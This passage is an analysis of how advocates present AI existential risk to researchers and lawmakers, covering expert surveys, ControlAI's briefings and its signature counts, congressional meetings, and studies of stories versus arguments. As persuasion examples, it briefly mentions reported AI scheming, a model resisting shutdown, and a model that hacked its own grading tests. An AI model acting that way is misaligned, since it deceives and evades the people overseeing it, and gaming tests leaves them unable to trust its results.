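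They also weaken the case of anyone who is sceptical mainly because advanced AI seems far off. In Field's survey, 42% of experts agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too distant to be worth worrying about. The sceptics in the eight-week argument were mostly superforecasters, who as a group did worst at predicting the speed of progress. Speed was also one of the four things they still disputed.

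But rapid progress has little bearing on the other three disagreements. A researcher can accept all of Todd's figures and still believe that ordinary training will keep AI systems under control. An advocate who shows this researcher another graph of rising test scores has not addressed that belief.

### Unfamiliarity or rejection

Experts may be sceptical because they do not know the argument for existential risk, or because they know it and think it is wrong. Field favours the first explanation. In Field's survey, 63% of experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind the third step of the general argument. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks.

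The correlation was weak, though (r = −0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Much of the correlation may come from the small group of safety researchers, who presumably know the terms best and rated "generally overstated" at 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. People already worried about AI also have more reason to learn the terms.

Gates's interviews give the unfamiliarity explanation some further support. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and those who had not thought about advanced AI before seemed more likely to revise their estimates. Newcomers at Nate Soares's Harvard talk also changed their minds more than people who already knew the subject.

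The eight-week argument is the best evidence that sceptics reject the case for considered reasons, because those who took part understood it and still gave it a very low probability. The researchers Gates interviewed also had counterarguments. Many expected companies to test AI systems and fix any problems before release, or said that alignment didn't need to be perfect. These are disagreements about how well safety work will go, and explaining the terms won't resolve them.

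Other objections are harder to classify. Some of the researchers said that designers wouldn't give an AI a dangerous objective. This could be a considered prediction, or they may not have heard the argument that developers cannot program a system's goals directly. An advocate can ask a follow-up question to find out which it is.

Many experts are also less sceptical than they sound. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. These experts may object to exaggerated warnings more than to the idea that AI could be dangerous, so a dramatic story is a poor way to approach them.

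Many researchers who have never looked into AI risk are probably sceptical because they don't know the arguments, while those who have looked into it are more likely to have considered the arguments and rejected them. To measure how much each reason matters, someone could teach instrumental convergence to a randomly chosen half of a large group of researchers and see whether they become more concerned than the others.

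A takeover story is a poor way to introduce AI risk to either informed sceptics or newcomers, because it assumes that training produces dangerous goals. Informed sceptics dispute that assumption, and newcomers need it explained. The story is more useful for someone like Inference Magazine's reviewer, who already expects rapid progress and wants to argue about its consequences.

With other researchers, an advocate could ask, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, what finding would change their minds. In the eight-week argument, one of the most informative answers on both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. Gates and Burns's participants similarly preferred to hear from people in their own field. This suggests that one respected researcher who comes to take the risk seriously may influence colleagues more than a better story would.

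## Briefing lawmakers on AI risk

Most lawmakers, unlike most machine learning researchers, can't judge a technical claim about AI for themselves. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), sends advisers to brief British politicians. One adviser, Leticia García Martínez, estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that 80–85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

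### How a briefing runs

García Martínez offers talking points rather than a script, but the order she favours is fairly clear:

1. She shows the 2023 statement on extinction risk with its list of signatories, and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are.
2. She explains that companies train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and can't easily see how the result works. Her phrase for this is "AI is grown, not built".
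3. She describes things AI systems have done, such as the scheming that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2024.
4. She asks the lawmaker to support a campaign statement publicly.

Other advocates use much the same order. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* offers a handout for American congressional offices that covers who is raising the alarm, how fast AI is improving, what systems have already done and what Congress could do.

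García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because the lawmaker will probably ask "How so?" and she then has to prove something alarming with no authority of her own. She opens with the signatories instead. The lawmaker reads down the list and sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates is on it. She says the names surprised her too, and she wanted to know what was worrying these people. She still has to explain the risk, but the lawmaker now wants to know why a Nobel laureate believes in it. If a lawmaker objects that company heads exaggerate to attract investment, she points to Hinton and to employees who gave up shares to speak out.

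García Martínez doesn't bring up scheming or escape until she has explained how AI works, citing Yudkowsky's essay on inferential distance. A system schemes when it secretly pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, and many people assume that only a conscious or evil system could do this. A lawmaker who thinks programmers write every line of an AI system may take a story about a model resisting shutdown for a bug or a film plot. Explaining training first lets the lawmaker see the incident as evidence for the general argument. In a later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she says parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed such behaviour.

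An incident that nobody arranged, such as the model that hacked its own grading system, is harder to dismiss than one that researchers set up. In most of Apollo's tests, researchers gave a model a goal and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else, so a well-informed aide could object that they had staged the conflict.

García Martínez also has a practical reason to leave out detail. Constituents and colleagues will ask a lawmaker why they signed, and a lawmaker who can't repeat the argument will be reluctant to speak about it. She likes to point out that bridges, drugs and aircraft have to meet safety standards before anyone uses them, but has found that even this helpful comparison can shift the conversation from AI to bridges.

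Applied to the sample pitch, her method gives something like this:

> In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Part of the problem is that companies train an AI system and watch how it behaves, rather than writing its goals into it. One model learned to hack the tests that graded it, and wrote "let's hack" before doing so. Congress should require independent safety tests before the most capable systems go into use.

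This version puts existential risk first, but it attributes the alarming claim to the signatories and includes no takeover story. The speaker's own claims are much easier to check.

### Counting the supporters

The first staffers and MPs to see ControlAI's campaign statement predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, a third of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported it. By February 2026, she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and the rest to staff alone. The campaign then had more than 100 supporters.

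It would be a mistake to divide 100 by 126 and conclude that about 80% of the parliamentarians signed, because some supporters never had a briefing. lgonza and a co-author analysed the campaign up to 5 May 2026, when it had 125 supporters, and put the conversion rate at about 48.5%. The published rates differ partly because they measure different things:

| Rate | Who counts as a success | Out of whom |
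|---|---|---|
| One in three (May 2025) | Lawmakers who backed the campaign | All the lawmakers García Martínez had met |
| 48.5% (May 2026) | Lawmakers who signed after a meeting | Lawmakers who had a meeting and did not already back the campaign |
| 8.9% (May 2026) | All 125 supporters | All parliamentarians |

The briefings' success rate may also have risen. García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to win over, because signing seemed riskier when nobody else had done it. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues. The count in May 2025 would also have missed anyone who took a few months to decide.

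The analysis is less independent of ControlAI than it looks. Members of Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, wrote it and got much of their data from ControlAI. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, also reports that about one in two British lawmakers go on to support the campaign after a briefing, but this figure probably comes from the same count.

Many supporters also seem to have signed for reasons other than a briefing. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May 2026. Even if each was with a different lawmaker, a 48.5% success rate would produce about 78 of the 125 signatures. According to the analysis, emails from constituents account for only five to ten of the remaining 47. Most of the other lawmakers probably signed because a colleague had, or because ControlAI wrote to them. Colleagues' signatures may persuade a backbencher more than anything an adviser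 says about how AI works.

### What the signatures show

The campaign's firmest result is that people signed, even though some staffers and MPs had said nobody would. It is much harder to say what persuaded the signatories.

García Martínez at first looked for lawmakers already interested in AI. She later emailed parliamentarians more widely and was surprised by how many agreed to meet, but she doesn't say how many never replied. Those who ignored her emails could well be the most sceptical.

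There was also no comparison group of similar lawmakers who first heard the bare claim, a takeover story, or a pitch about deepfakes. García Martínez thinks that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI have made parliamentarians more receptive, so present harms may have helped her even though she didn't open with them.

ControlAI could test its opening by choosing between two versions at random. With 80 lawmakers in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 percentage points, for example 60% against 38%. The test could therefore show whether opening with the bare claim is much worse than the alternative, but it could not reliably detect a small difference.

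The statement is also milder than the word "extinction" suggests. It correctly says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for advancing science and medicine, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation. A cautious MP could sign it without personally predicting that anyone will die. ControlAI now argues for a prohibition on superintelligence, and some supporters have called for one in Parliament, but the number who signed the first statement doesn't show how many would back a ban.

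lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others to judge whether 125 supporters is a lot. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI's rate is about 94. But only about 46 of ControlAI's supporters are MPs, and the rest sit in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, but its cause was far more familiar and its leaders were well connected. ControlAI has done very well for a campaign on a new issue with about three full-time advisers, but it has not won over MPs unusually fast.

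Signing a statement is also different from voting for a law. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence, and in March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties backed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. Ministers decide most of what becomes law in Britain. The same analysis found that over about the same period, they had at least 530 documented meetings with the AI industry or its allies and roughly one with ControlAI.

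### Meetings in Washington

Akash Wasil met congressional staffers 50 to 70 times in May and June 2023, while working with the Center for AI Safety. Akash and hath's dialogue *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes the meetings. After introductions, Wasil would mention the 2023 statement once it was public, talk about global security risks from advanced AI, outline some ideas for regulation and then stop for questions.

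Wasil had expected staffers to laugh at talk of extinction, but most had no strong opinion and were eager for someone to explain the basics, and some were already worried. Staffers rarely planned to do anything about the problem, though, and were typically glad that somebody else was working on it. About 10% of offices were considering introducing legislation or taking a major part in someone else's. Wasil counted about four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction risk and were in a position to help.

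In these meetings, Wasil included loss of control in a longer list of dangers and rarely made it the main point, so the meetings did not test blunt warnings. Wasil would emphasise it more if doing the meetings again.

Polite reactions are also hard to interpret. Staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, and García Martínez says the same of British parliamentarians. Wasil and García Martínez therefore looked for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague, as signs of interest. One reader of Wasil's account, who had tried similar work in Washington, argued that the least powerful offices are the easiest to visit and that much of their staff's job is to make people feel heard.

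Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, conceded part of this point. He wrote that even the most unwelcome groups can often get a meeting or two, because refusing would cause offence. His own organisation had 406 congressional meetings in under two years, many of them with senior staff. It asked for mandatory audits of the most advanced AI systems and did not advocate a pause. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed. Very few bills of any kind passed in that Congress, so this is weak evidence of how well the pitch worked. Green-Lowe was writing an appeal for money to keep the organisation open, which gave him a reason to stress its successes.

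Lawmakers and staff on both sides of the Atlantic wanted to know what to do next. Many staffers asked Wasil for draft legislation, which he didn't have. A British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up next steps earlier, a change that research on fear appeals supports.

### Officials who have read the stories

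There is little public evidence of how officials respond to takeover stories, and much of it comes from people who want the stories to succeed. The most senior known reader of *AI 2027* is JD Vance. Soares recounts in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that shortly after reading *AI 2027*, Vance was asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

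Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign because Vance seemed intent on the race, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real problem instead of treating AI as an ordinary industry. Both could be right. The committee in *AI 2027* faces almost exactly this choice, and a reader could believe the whole story and still conclude that losing the race is the greater danger. Vance may also have held this view before reading it. The story seems to have given him a vivid picture of the dilemma, but nobody has traced a policy decision to it the way people traced biodefence spending to *The Cobra Event*.

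*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* combines the general argument with a takeover story, so we can't tell from reactions to the book which part persuaded readers. Soares says he and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. A page on the book's website, *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, quotes several former officials, including Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, who called the issue "incredibly serious".

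Elected officials were much more cautious, and most declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but in mid-2025 none would endorse it in public. Private praise carries little political risk and may be only politeness, but it could also mean that politicians are more worried than they admit. Soares describes a dinner at which the other guests cautiously suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

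Members of Congress have since raised such fears publicly. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a House subcommittee roundtable that April. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the experts whether humanity might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Many members worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because of its hacking abilities. Others asked about fake pornographic images, energy use and government data. The account mentions neither *AI 2027* nor the book. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos may have done more to prompt the discussion than any scenario.

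### Experiments on legislators

Anecdotes can't show whether stories persuade legislators more than arguments do, and few researchers have managed to run experiments on legislators. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, notes that there is little direct evidence that information of any kind affects which policies legislators support.

The best test of stories is discouraging. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) invited all 7,387 American state legislators with a valid email address to take part in a study of childcare policy, and analysed responses from 623. Each legislator read one of three messages or none. One message argued for state spending on childcare. Another put the same arguments into a story about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who can't find affordable care for their two children.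 The third combined the argument with a shorter version of the story.

None of the messages increased support for the policies. Compared with legislators who read nothing, those who read the story were less willing to take actions such as introducing the policy for debate (0.36 points lower on a seven-point scale, d of about 0.23). They also agreed more with arguments against the policies, such as the claim that parents should plan to stay at home. The story weakened favourable beliefs about childcare more among Republicans than among Democrats. Adding the short story to the argument made no clear difference.

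The fall in willingness to act only just reached statistical significance, and fewer than one in ten invited legislators are in the results, so the backfire effect may not be reliable. The lack of any benefit is more informative, because the same story increased support among the general public in a study the researchers ran that autumn. Tests of AI messages on voters may therefore be a poor guide to what works on legislators.

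Winett and colleagues suggest that the legislators already had voting records on childcare and saw it in partisan terms. Fewer legislators have a settled position on AI takeover, so a story about it may meet less resistance. But a takeover story gives a hostile legislator much more to dispute, because childcare is a familiar problem and nobody doubts that couples like Alisha and Jason exist.

Older research is more favourable to stories. Winett and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Niederdeppe and others as evidence that stories can shift policymakers' attitudes. In 2011 Ross Brownson and colleagues gave American state policymakers briefs on breast cancer screening that used either data or a story. Legislators said they were most likely to use a brief with data about their state, while staffers preferred one based on a story. This suggests bringing different material to legislators than to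 their staff, but the researchers measured whether people expected to use the brief, not whether it changed their minds.

In Brown School's *Legislators who prioritize fighting cancer more likely to base decisions on research*, Brownson recommends giving policymakers a compelling story from someone they respect. That advice comes from a survey, so it reflects what policymakers say they find useful. ControlAI follows half of it by starting with people lawmakers respect.

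Legislators can respond differently to dry evidence, too. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* describes a trial in which researchers emailed state legislators briefs about childhood trauma, some of which included figures on its cost to the state. The figures' effect on whether legislators engaged with the material depended on their party.

### The case for saying it plainly

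Soares argues that many people who work on AI policy hide what they believe, and that lawmakers notice. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that he says would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He thinks politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate a normal industry, and that the mild request made the warning suspicious, because people who really thought everyone might die would have asked for more than paperwork.

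That objection applies to the sample pitch, which goes from the permanent loss of human control to a request for safety tests. But a modest request can be sincere, as when fire departments ask people to install smoke alarms because fires kill. The speaker can reduce the suspicion by saying that the tests are a first step and explaining what should happen if a system fails them.

Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already decided to be blunt. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) says it wants major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people had advised it to be more diplomatic, stay close to accepted opinion and save its credibility. It refused for three reasons: many other groups already take that approach, audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and only the full message will motivate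 measures as drastic as a shutdown. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings in the short term.

The last of these reasons depends on how bad the situation is. If only a worldwide shutdown would prevent extinction, as MIRI believes, a softened message that leads to a weak law achieves very little. Someone who thinks that audits and emergency powers would substantially reduce the risk has much more to lose from being left out of the meeting.

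### The case for moderation

A friend of Soares who helped write SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson from the veto. The friend thought that the bill was slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law. Soares admits that the episode fits both views. The friend was later surprised by how strong the endorsements for Soares's book were, but pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

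Wasil, who is sympathetic to directness, also thought that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were completely open about their views. In a reply to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, another writer argues that not seeming ashamed is mostly a special case of personal confidence. If so, an advocate could get much of the benefit by asking for audits without apology. Soares, however, says that by courage he means the content of the message, not the speaker's manner.

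How frankly to describe the danger and how much to ask for are separate choices. ControlAI spoke frankly about extinction from the first meeting, but initially asked only for regulation the government had already promised. Its results are therefore good evidence against avoiding the word "extinction", but little evidence of how lawmakers would respond to someone who opens by demanding a shutdown.

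Another argument for frankness, from García Martínez, is that lawmakers compare notes. An advocate who softens the message for one party will eventually contradict what they told another and lose the trust of both. An advocate can still ask for a modest law, but has to give everyone the same account of the danger.

Blunt and moderate groups may also affect each other. If Fink and colleagues' results for extreme messages carry over, MIRI's call for a shutdown could make Green-Lowe's audits look like a reasonable compromise. It could also lead a busy staffer to decide that everyone who worries about AI is an extremist and stop answering their emails. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more often.
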